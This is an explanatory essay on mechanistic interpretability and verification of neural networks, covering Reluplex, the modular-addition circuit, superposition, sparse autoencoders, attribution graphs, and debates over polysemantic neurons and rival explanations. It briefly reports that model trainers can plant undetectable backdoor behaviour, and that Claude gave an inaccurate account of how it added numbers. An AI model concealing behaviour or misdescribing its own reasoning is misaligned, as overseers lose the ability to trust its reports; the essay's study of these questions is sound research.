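If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness means that every general method will be slow on some networks. It implies nothing about any particular network, because it is a property of an infinite collection of problems. The proofs use networks that encode difficult puzzles, whereas training produces networks that recognise moles or predict text.

Katz and colleagues tested this on 45 networks from a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which gives 2^300 on/off combinations, too many to check one by one. Their program, Reluplex, puts off splitting the problem into on and off cases for each ReLU as long as it can, and often never has to. It proved that 42 of the networks would never advise an aircraft to stay on course in certain situations where another aircraft was directly ahead. For another property, it succeeded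 on 41 networks and ran out of time on four. The 41 proofs took about four and a half days of computing in total and required about 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of 2^300. The program also found an input for which one network gave the wrong advice.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes Reluplex as promising in practice despite its exponential worst case. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex for convolutional networks, which are often used for images. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate some circuit problems into logic puzzles for SAT solvers, programs that often solve large puzzles quickly even though the general problem is NP-complete.

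There is also evidence that trained networks have some internal order. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) argues that networks are not arbitrary black boxes, citing circuits that researchers have already found. But nobody has proved that training avoids hard cases, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* calls relating worst-case theory to real trained models "a central challenge".

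Success with 300 neurons does not guarantee success with a large language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used formal verification to compare parts of small language models, including GPT-2, with more readable networks trained to imitate those parts. Verification programs could not yet handle a whole model, so Ladner and Althoff checked each layer separately. They also had to construct each layer's range of possible inputs instead of tracing it from the original text. The failure of current programs on large models does not show that the models are hard in the sense of the theorems, so better programs may succeed.

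Some hard cases could arise from ordinary training. Suppose a network learned to multiply pairs of 300-digit primes. We might understand exactly how it worked, but working backwards from its output to its inputs would mean factoring a 600-digit number. Nobody has published a fast way to do that on ordinary computers. Other cases could be deliberate. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can sometimes plant behaviour that no efficient inspection can detect.

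For most trained networks, however, nobody has evidence that they are hard cases for the questions people want to answer.

### Faster machines face the same limit

Hardness theorems apply to every feasible reasoner, including a superintelligent AI. More speed helps little when the work grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If a computer can check every combination of 60 binary inputs in a day, one a million times faster can do the same for only about 80 inputs, because each extra input doubles the work and 2^20 is about a million.

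The theorems are therefore poor evidence for a specifically human limit. If people cannot find the smallest sufficient reason for a network's output, an AI may be unable to find it either. Evidence for a human limit would come from questions that machines can answer and people cannot. People could not work through the 1.5 million case splits by hand, for example, but Katz and colleagues wrote the program that made them, and they know what it proved and how.

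## How much of real networks has been explained so far?

Researchers have explained a few small networks almost completely. In large language models, they have explained only some of the features and some of the steps behind particular answers. Since October 2026, they have been arguing about whether large models were always easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed.

### A network that adds by rotation

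The best-known complete explanation is of a small transformer that adds whole numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, so the answer is 17. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums until it got nearly all the others right, then worked out how it calculated the answers.

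The network treats numbers as angles. Imagine a wheel with 113 evenly spaced marks. To add 70 and 60, turn the wheel by 70 marks and then by another 60. It passes its starting point once and stops at mark 17, so the wheel takes care of the subtraction. The network does this in three steps, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number:

1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
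2. It combines these into the coordinates of the total angle, using two formulas from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)) and picks the highest.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. When a = 70, b = 60 and c = 17, a + b − c is 113, so the score is exactly 1.

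If k is 1, the wrong answers 16 and 18 score 0.998, so a tiny error could put one of them ahead of 17, which scores 1. If k is 41, each mark is a turn of about 131 degrees and 16 scores only −0.65, but 6 and 28 score 0.998. Adding the two sets of scores widens the gap, because 17 gets 2 and no other answer gets more than about 1.84. The network used five values of k, one of them 41.

Reading the weights one by one would not have revealed this. Nanda and colleagues noticed repeating patterns in the activations and used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves. A formula with only the five waves accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. The network failed when they removed those waves from the computation, and did slightly better than before when they removed everything else. The explanation is still incomplete, since a simple formula with one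 wave described 433 of the 512 neurons well, but not the other 79.

The network memorised its training sums early on but failed on new ones for a long time, until its accuracy on them suddenly rose. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Once Nanda and colleagues had worked out how the network did the sums, they could track the rotation mechanism through training, and they found that it had been growing gradually while the test scores barely moved.

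In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59, and some of them used a different method that avoids the multiplications in step 2. These networks also put a and b on a circle, but then took the midpoint between the two points, which requires only addition. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line. These lines divide the circle like a pizza. If a and b are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet, and the answer is hard to read. The scores in these networks therefore depend on how far apart a and b are, which gave Zhong and colleagues one way to distinguish them from networks that add angles. Other networks used a mixture of methods, or several copies of one method side by side.

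A small change in the design, such as whether the network could learn where to direct its attention, was enough to make training produce a different method of modular addition. Someone who had explained only the first network might have assumed that transformers in general used its method.

### Neurons with several meanings

*The world inside neural networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that language models also represent the days of the week and the months of the year as loops. This makes sense because finding the day four days after Saturday is addition modulo 7.

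But the network that Nanda and colleagues studied did only one task, and they knew what it was. A language model uses the same weights to write poems, correct code and translate Bengali, so researchers first need to divide it into parts that they can understand separately. Neurons are the obvious candidates. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected neurons in earlier text models by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

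Many other neurons responded to unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two in ResNet50, an image classifier. One responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. The most famous example comes from InceptionV1, which Google built in 2014 to recognise images. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

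One possible reason is that neurons are the wrong axes. A map can use north and east as its axes, or two axes turned by 45 degrees. The towns stay where they are, but each coordinate now mixes north with east. Similarly, a network might represent "cat" and "car" along directions that each combine several neurons, as long as the later weights read those directions correctly.

The ReLU function limits this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. Rescaling h1 in the "exclusive or" network left the answers unchanged, but mixing h1 with h2 before the ReLU would have changed them. This is some reason to treat neurons as natural parts of a network. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* acknowledges that such functions tend to concentrate meaning in single neurons, though not enough to eliminate polysemantic ones.

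For several years, most researchers preferred another explanation, superposition. This is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, using only two activations, which may be negative:

| Feature present | First activation | Second activation |
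|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, the network multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's row, adds the results and applies a ReLU. If only A is present, the sum is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The ReLU leaves the 1 unchanged and turns the negative sums into 0, so the network recovers the values of all three features exactly from two numbers.

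If A and B are both present, their activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, so the checks for A and B each give only 0.5. If all three features are present, the activations cancel and the network detects nothing. These failures hardly matter if the features are rare. When each feature is present one time in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more occur together only about three times in 10,000.

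A real network has thousands of activations at each step, enough for far more overlapping directions than there are neurons. If large models store features as such directions, each neuron takes part in many features, and its activation alone doesn't identify any one of them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a consensus that researchers must look beyond single neurons to find the underlying features.

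### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating overlapping features. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. For a list of activations x, it computes

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here f says how strongly each feature in the dictionary is present, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those features. Training minimises

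‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σfᵢ

The first term measures how badly the dictionary rebuilds the activations, and the second penalizes the use of many features at once. A larger λ gives a shorter but less complete description. A person, or now usually another language model, then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and tries to name the feature.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They turned its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, most of them easier to understand than the neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and a larger group at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and built three dictionaries of features, the largest with about 34 million. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *i am the golden gate bridge* that the group also found the model's individual neurons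 harder to interpret than the features.

One feature corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers boosted it, Claude brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything. This is better evidence than giving the feature a plausible name, because it shows that the feature influences what the model writes.

The dictionaries still left a good deal out. They covered only one layer in the middle of the model, and Templeton and colleagues reported that the dictionaries accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in that layer's activations. About two-thirds of the entries in the largest dictionary never became active, and it contained features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all.

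The missing third may be more or less important than its size suggests, since it could be mostly noise or could include rare facts and fine distinctions. A test on another model suggests that the losses are serious. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI built a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 and replaced some of the model's activations with versions rebuilt from the dictionary. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists such errors among the field's unsolved problems.

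Barez and colleagues list other problems with the dictionaries. Many features never activate, and some are duplicates. As a dictionary grows, one feature may split into several narrower ones. One feature may also absorb another, so that a feature for words beginning with "s", for instance, does not activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. Training the same autoencoder from different starting weights can also produce a different dictionary. If the autoencoder were simply finding features that already exist in the model, that should happen much less.

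By 2025, many researchers had lost confidence in the approach. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that seemed to mean "God" but turned out to respond to many kinds of vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no obvious connection. In practical tasks such as lie detection, the features generally worked no better than simpler methods.

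### Following one answer through a model

To explain a model, we need to know both what it represents and how it uses those representations. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another while a model produces a particular answer. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons, built from millions of features, and ran it on a single prompt. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones, then deleted the weakest connections until a person could read the graph.

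In one simple case, the model was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So at least part of the computation went through the step of identifying the state, and the model had not merely memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

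Some of the other findings surprised the researchers. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes how they asked Claude to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, although the researchers had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the answer while another computed the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the computation in the graph.

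These examples are the method's successes. The researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which were mostly short. It took someone several hours to make sense of one graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. A graph also includes error terms, which stand for whatever the features failed to capture, and it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. In a smaller model they also studied, the substitute by itself chose the same next word as the original only about half the time.

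The figure of a quarter is also the researchers' own estimate of how often they were satisfied, not the share of the model they had explained. Each graph describes only one run on one prompt. Some mechanisms probably recur across many prompts, as the step from a city to its state must, but researchers have to check each one.

### Networks trained to be easier to read

Another approach is to train models that are easier to interpret, rather than trying to interpret existing ones. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest model, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so its inputs and outputs were easier to trace.

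They gave these models small programming tasks, and for each task removed as much of the model as they could without ruining its performance. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In the circuit that remained, one neuron detects whether there is a quotation mark, and another distinguishes double from single. An attention block finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position, and the model then writes the matching mark. On average, the circuits for these tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

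Sparse models, however, need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models offered a better balance between ability and readability, but had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Leading language models have thousands of times as many. Also, understanding a sparse model does not explain the models that people already use. To begin addressing this, the OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate activations between them.

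In November 2026, Barez and colleagues concluded that methods for understanding models had fallen behind what the models could do, and that the gap could widen. They distinguish researchers with the ambitious aim of complete mechanistic understanding from pragmatic ones, who judge a method by whether it helps with a specific safety task. They also say it is unclear whether current methods can catch the dangerous failures that ordinary testing misses.

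### Were the neurons readable all along?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, challenging the reason for building dictionaries. He argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early, a decision he had helped persuade them to make. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that could explain hardly any of the neurons in a language model.

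He went back to the cat-and-car neuron and spent a few seconds wondering what its images might have in common. He decided that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both contain a V. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Rounded shapes suppress it, and according to the Hindustan Times, it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says the same network has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, which as far as he knows nobody had noticed.

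In the essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length on his blog, Cammarata writes that "polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", because it means only that nobody has a good explanation yet. The researcher may have poor tools or the wrong explanation, or the network may have learned badly. Superposition is another possibility, but Cammarata thinks the most common cause is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and acquires related ones during training. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

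Under superposition, a network can put unrelated features in the same neuron because they rarely occur at the same time, whereas recursive generalisation predicts that features sharing a neuron have related meanings, even if the relation is hard to see. Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", to web addresses encoded in Base64 and to some Bengali, and at first thought the mixture was arbitrary. When he decoded the addresses, they contained words with "pr", and translating the Bengali apparently revealed a similar connection.

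The obvious worry is that a determined observer can find a connection between almost any group of things. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a Hyperdimensional essay sympathetic to Cammarata, Dean Ball invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, then points out that Italy produces all of them. Ball uses the example to show how a jumble can make sense from the right point of view, but it also shows how easy it is to think of a theme after seeing the list. Kiwifruit and warships come from many countries, so the Italian theme would explain the neuron's responses only if the neuron ignored the same products from elsewhere.

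"V-shaped" is a better description than this, because it correctly implies that a bullet train should activate the neuron and a snail's shell should not, but it is still incomplete. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. A user who wanted to know whether the neuron would respond to a particular cat might need both descriptions.

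### From 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent?

Cammarata also gives figures for language models, which attracted the most attention. They look like spectacular progress, but they measure different things.

| | GPT-2 XL in 2023 | GPT-2 XL in 2026 | Qwen3-32B in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | All 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | A preliminary audit of neuron poles |
| Explainer | GPT-4 | Cammarata with current AI tools | Current AI tools and models |
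| Standard | The explanation predicts the neuron's activations well enough | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that met it | 1.7 per cent | About 70 per cent | About 90 per cent |

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. Neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, can take large positive or large negative values, and the two ends may respond to different things. Because the audit counted poles separately, a neuron that was strongly positive on recipes and strongly negative on legal documents would provide two clean results, even though the neuron as a whole has two meanings. About 7 per cent of the poles in the audit had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Head Topics adds that the percentages depend on where he set his thresholds.

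The two figures for GPT-2 XL concern the same model but use different standards. The sample is large enough, since a result of 70 per cent from 500 random neurons is probably accurate to within about four points. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron from examples of text that activated it, then used the explanation to guess the neuron's activations on other text. The explanation's score depended on how closely the guesses matched the actual activations. "Things with a V shape" might correctly name a neuron's main meaning and still fail such a test, because it leaves out how strongly the neuron responds to a blurred or shallow V.

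Some of the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools, since GPT-4 is far weaker than current models at this sort of work. Some must also come from the easier standard. Separating the two would require applying the 2023 test to the new explanations. Mowshowitz likewise objects that the headline comparison, from 1.7 to 90 per cent, is not like for like.

Earlier work by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, gives the essay some support. It found that a model's computation can be traced using about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. If so, researchers may not need an autoencoder's dictionary, with its errors and missing features, to get a short list of parts. But ten neurons might account for an answer even if nobody could say what any of them was for.

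Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and promises a companion paper with the technical details, including results from models with up to trillions of parameters. In October, with the companion paper still unpublished, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that the essay might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history", while several interpretability researchers said it was merely good work.

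### Knowing the neurons without knowing the network

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now runs interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is one of those who are not convinced. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

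This disagreement is partly about words. Cammarata says a neuron with two or three related meanings should count as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats them as similar. Nanda could accept every observation about the "iy" neuron and still say it has several meanings. Opacity depends on whether the description lets someone predict when the neuron will fire and what happens next, which a percentage of "clean" neurons does not measure.

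Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one obvious meaning. He argues that people must also know how neurons work together in circuits, and that it will be hard to guarantee they have the complete picture. In a joke example from the Hindustan Times article, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The same problem occurs in the "exclusive or" network. "Counts the inputs that are on" and "both inputs are on" accurately describe its two neurons, but nobody could work out from those descriptions that the network computes "exclusive or" without also knowing that the output weights are 1 and −2.

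Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. If 2 to 4 per cent of the poles are not understood, that leaves between 65,000 and 130,000 unexplained. An answer that depends on 100 poles chosen at random would involve about three that nobody understands and seven with two functions. This would be good enough for many purposes, but it might not be enough to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour, because the behaviour could depend on exactly those three.

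Cammarata expects the gaps to fill in. He compares the work to a crossword, in which each answer narrows down the others, and argues that neurons in bigger models are more specific and therefore easier to recognise. He also thinks of a neuron less as a name for a thing and more as a gate that lets some signals through to part of the network and blocks others. This brings him closer to Nanda's view, because describing a gate requires describing what is on either side of it.

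The essay does include an experiment on a group of neurons. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. To do this, it has to identify the film's hero, Simba, and then answer a question about him. When Cammarata's team removed a group of 18 neurons connected with the film, the model answered "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 24 per cent, whereas removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 91 per cent.

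So the 18 neurons matter to the answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks what else such an experiment shows. He did not have the original group, so he selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each. On two-step questions like the riddle, he replaced the activations of the 12 neurons with the values they have when the model answers only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In the three models he tried, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer for 28 of 32 questions, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did. Replacing only some of the 12 was usually enough. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model and eight in another. A group chosen for one question still worked when he rephrased it, but had much less effect on other questions.

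In another experiment, Yavuz asked a model to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, and it also had an effect on new questions. Setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But when he replaced the 12 neurons' activations with the values from questions about other countries, nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the country, so they were probably supplying a constant signal that the model needs to answer at all. By the usual standards, the results of setting them to zero would have been enough to conclude that they help the model to recall capitals.

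## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is the right one?

An explanation of a network can convince everyone who reads it and still be false. The 12 neurons Yavuz studied seemed to help a model recall capitals until he tried a second kind of experiment. Two contradictory explanations can also fit every result so far equally well. Better controls can expose a false explanation, but it is less clear what could decide between two that fit, or whether there must be a way to decide.

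### Features in networks that have learned nothing

One way to catch false explanations is to apply the same method to a network that contains nothing to explain. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to build dictionaries of features. They compared trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, with versions whose weights were random. In one version, they replaced every trained weight with a random number, keeping only the average and spread of the originals, so that nothing the model had learned about language remained.

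The researchers trained autoencoders on all the versions and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. They gave another language model, Llama 3.1, texts that activated a feature, and it wrote a description of the feature. They then gave it texts with some words marked, and it used the description to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The usual measures of how well an autoencoder rebuilds the activations were often similar too. The scores fell almost to the level of guessing only in a control experiment that fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every word.

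The control suggests why random networks did so well. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the word "bridge" in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can pick out the resulting pattern in the activations. "The word 'bridge'" is then an accurate description of the feature, but the feature comes from the text, because the network has learned nothing about bridges.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In random models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer.

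Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder's features reflect something the model learned. They tested one family of models, and in the smallest ones the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Other researchers found that autoencoders recovered much more from a trained chess-playing model than from a random one. The evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude is also different, since boosting that feature changed what the model wrote.

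### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to track the photographs, because it tested many places without allowing for chance matches. If a test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, 1,000 tests on noise will produce about 50 false alarms.

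*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. In the paper's small demonstration, BERT, an older language model, processed 300 sentences from film reviews after all its weights had been randomised. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance.

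A standard correction for the number of tests would remove the first result. The second is harder to dismiss, because the classifier does beat chance. It can do so because a random network preserves some information about the words it reads, and words such as "awful" help predict the verdict. The classifier's success therefore doesn't show that BERT works out whether reviews are positive.

The paper therefore recommends comparing each finding with a null model, a network that lacks the supposed mechanism but is otherwise similar. Suppose a researcher scores an explanation on a trained network and on 20 random ones. If training made no difference, the trained network would score highest of the 21 about 4.8 per cent of the time. So if it does score highest, 20 random networks are enough to meet the usual 5 per cent standard, and the researcher doesn't have to retrain the original.

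The choice of null model matters because beating a completely random network shows only that training made some difference. To test whether one layer is responsible, a researcher can randomise that layer alone. In Yavuz's experiment on capitals, a control using values from other countries revealed a problem that the common control with random neurons did not reveal.

The paper also recommends that researchers state their uncertainty, for example by repeating the analysis with different data and starting points and reporting how much the explanation changes. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Cammarata's essay on readable neurons is partly exploratory, but a null model would help test its percentages by showing how often the same tools find "one main meaning" for a neuron in a random network.

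### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Even with a perfect control, rival explanations may fit the data equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could, in principle, determine its value. Suppose y = a·b·x, and measurements show that y is always six times x. The product a·b is identifiable because it must be 6, but the individual values of a and b are not. 2 and 3 fit as well as 1 and 6, and more measurements of x and y will not help.

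Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network with two layers of three neurons between its inputs and output to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough that they could check a very large number of possible explanations, which they did in two ways.

They first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that gave all the right answers. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps, such as "both inputs are on", that were consistent with the activations. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

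They then worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Several algorithms compute "exclusive or", giving the same answers through different intermediate steps. One checks that at least one input is on, but not both. Another checks whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first.

Researchers use interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run into another, to find out which steps a network goes through. Suppose a model correctly answers 14 to (4 + 3) × 2, and we suspect that certain neurons hold the sum in brackets. We run the model on (1 + 4) × 6 and copy those neurons' activations into the first run. If we are right, the model should now answer 10, which is 5 × 2. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

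Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for "exclusive or" and found 159 ways of matching them to a network's neurons with perfect accuracy. By the field's own standards, the network therefore used both algorithms, each in many different places.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of readings, but the effect levelled off after about four functions.

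These figures probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. A circuit and the same circuit with one idle connection would count as two. "Exclusive or" also has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one, and the problem also arose outside logic. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

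### Is a language model any different?

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, but there is evidence of the same problem there. Yavuz checked whether separate parts of his 12-neuron groups could each change a model's answer on their own, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, he found two non-overlapping sets of neurons that could each do it. This was more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though he chose the cutoff between more and less sure after seeing some of the results.

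*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a proof that very different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, and a reason to expect this. Suppose 40 parts of a model each add something between −1 and 1 to the score for an answer. There are over a trillion ways to choose some of the 40, but all the totals lie between −40 and 40. If we divide that range into a billion equal slots, each slot contains more than 1,000 choices on average. Many different sets of parts therefore give almost exactly the same total, and they produce the same answer if that answer wins by a clear margin.

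Some of these circuits may match the model only because their contributions happen to add up to the same output, but others reflect real duplication. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that several pathways in Llama-2 7B write the same answer at the same time. It also explains why two sound experiments on such a model can give conflicting results. If either of two pathways is enough to produce the answer, damaging one has no effect, so that pathway looks irrelevant. But if we damage both and then repair that one, the answer returns, so it looks essential.

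Replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit, as *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable in function, so the differences between them cannot all be harmless.

Researchers also cannot assume that an explanation of one network applies to another that behaves identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks, all of which perfectly tracked whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. The smallest group of units that carried this information consisted of two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in the remaining network.

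### Finding any algorithm in any network

To look for an algorithm in a network, researchers need a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. They usually allow only linear translations, which amount to turning the axes along which they read the activations. But some features may not be stored so simply, so there is reason to allow more complicated translations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be as complicated as needed, then under certain assumptions any algorithm that gives the right answers can be matched perfectly to any network that also gives them.

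The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that some pattern of activations in every layer can produce each possible output. A sufficiently complicated translation can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The match is perfect, but only because the translation itself runs the algorithm. Someone could similarly "find" a sonnet in a shopping list by using a codebook that turned each item into a line of verse.

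The proof shows only that such translations exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them from data. They gave models sentences to complete in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct completion is "Juana". The algorithm they looked for identifies the repeated name and picks the other. With complex translations, they matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, on examples they had not used to learn the translation. They could also match it, less closely, to small trained models that never learned the task. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in a model that had finished training and could do the task.

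Philosophers met this difficulty before neural networks became common. An early theory held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recall that "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this theory was too permissive, because almost anything could count as carrying out almost any computation.

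### Is there no single fact to know?

The last of the five grades of opacity applies when conflicting explanations fit every weight, run and experiment. These results do not show that any network belongs in that grade, because the rival explanations of the "exclusive or" network are known to fit only the tests that Méloux and colleagues applied. If two explanations predict different results for some other experiment, a researcher can carry it out, because any activation in a network can be changed and the network run again.

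Some explanations also seem to conflict only because each is incomplete. If two separate circuits in a network can each produce an answer, one explanation may describe the first circuit and another the second. The correct explanation includes both, and further experiments can show how much each circuit contributes when both are working.

Two explanations would be truly tied if they predicted the same result for every possible experiment. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Such a tie would matter to someone who wants to know what the network is "really" doing, but not to a doctor, because both explanations would lead her to expect the network to fail in the same cases.

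To reduce the number of rival explanations, most researchers begin by restricting the translations. Allowing only linear translations did separate trained from random networks in the experiment with names, but it can exclude features that a network stores in a more complicated way, and it does not exclude every false one. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear translations can combine causally unrelated features so that they look like the one a researcher expected to find. More flexible translations made this problem worse. One made it look as though the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether its verb was singular or plural.

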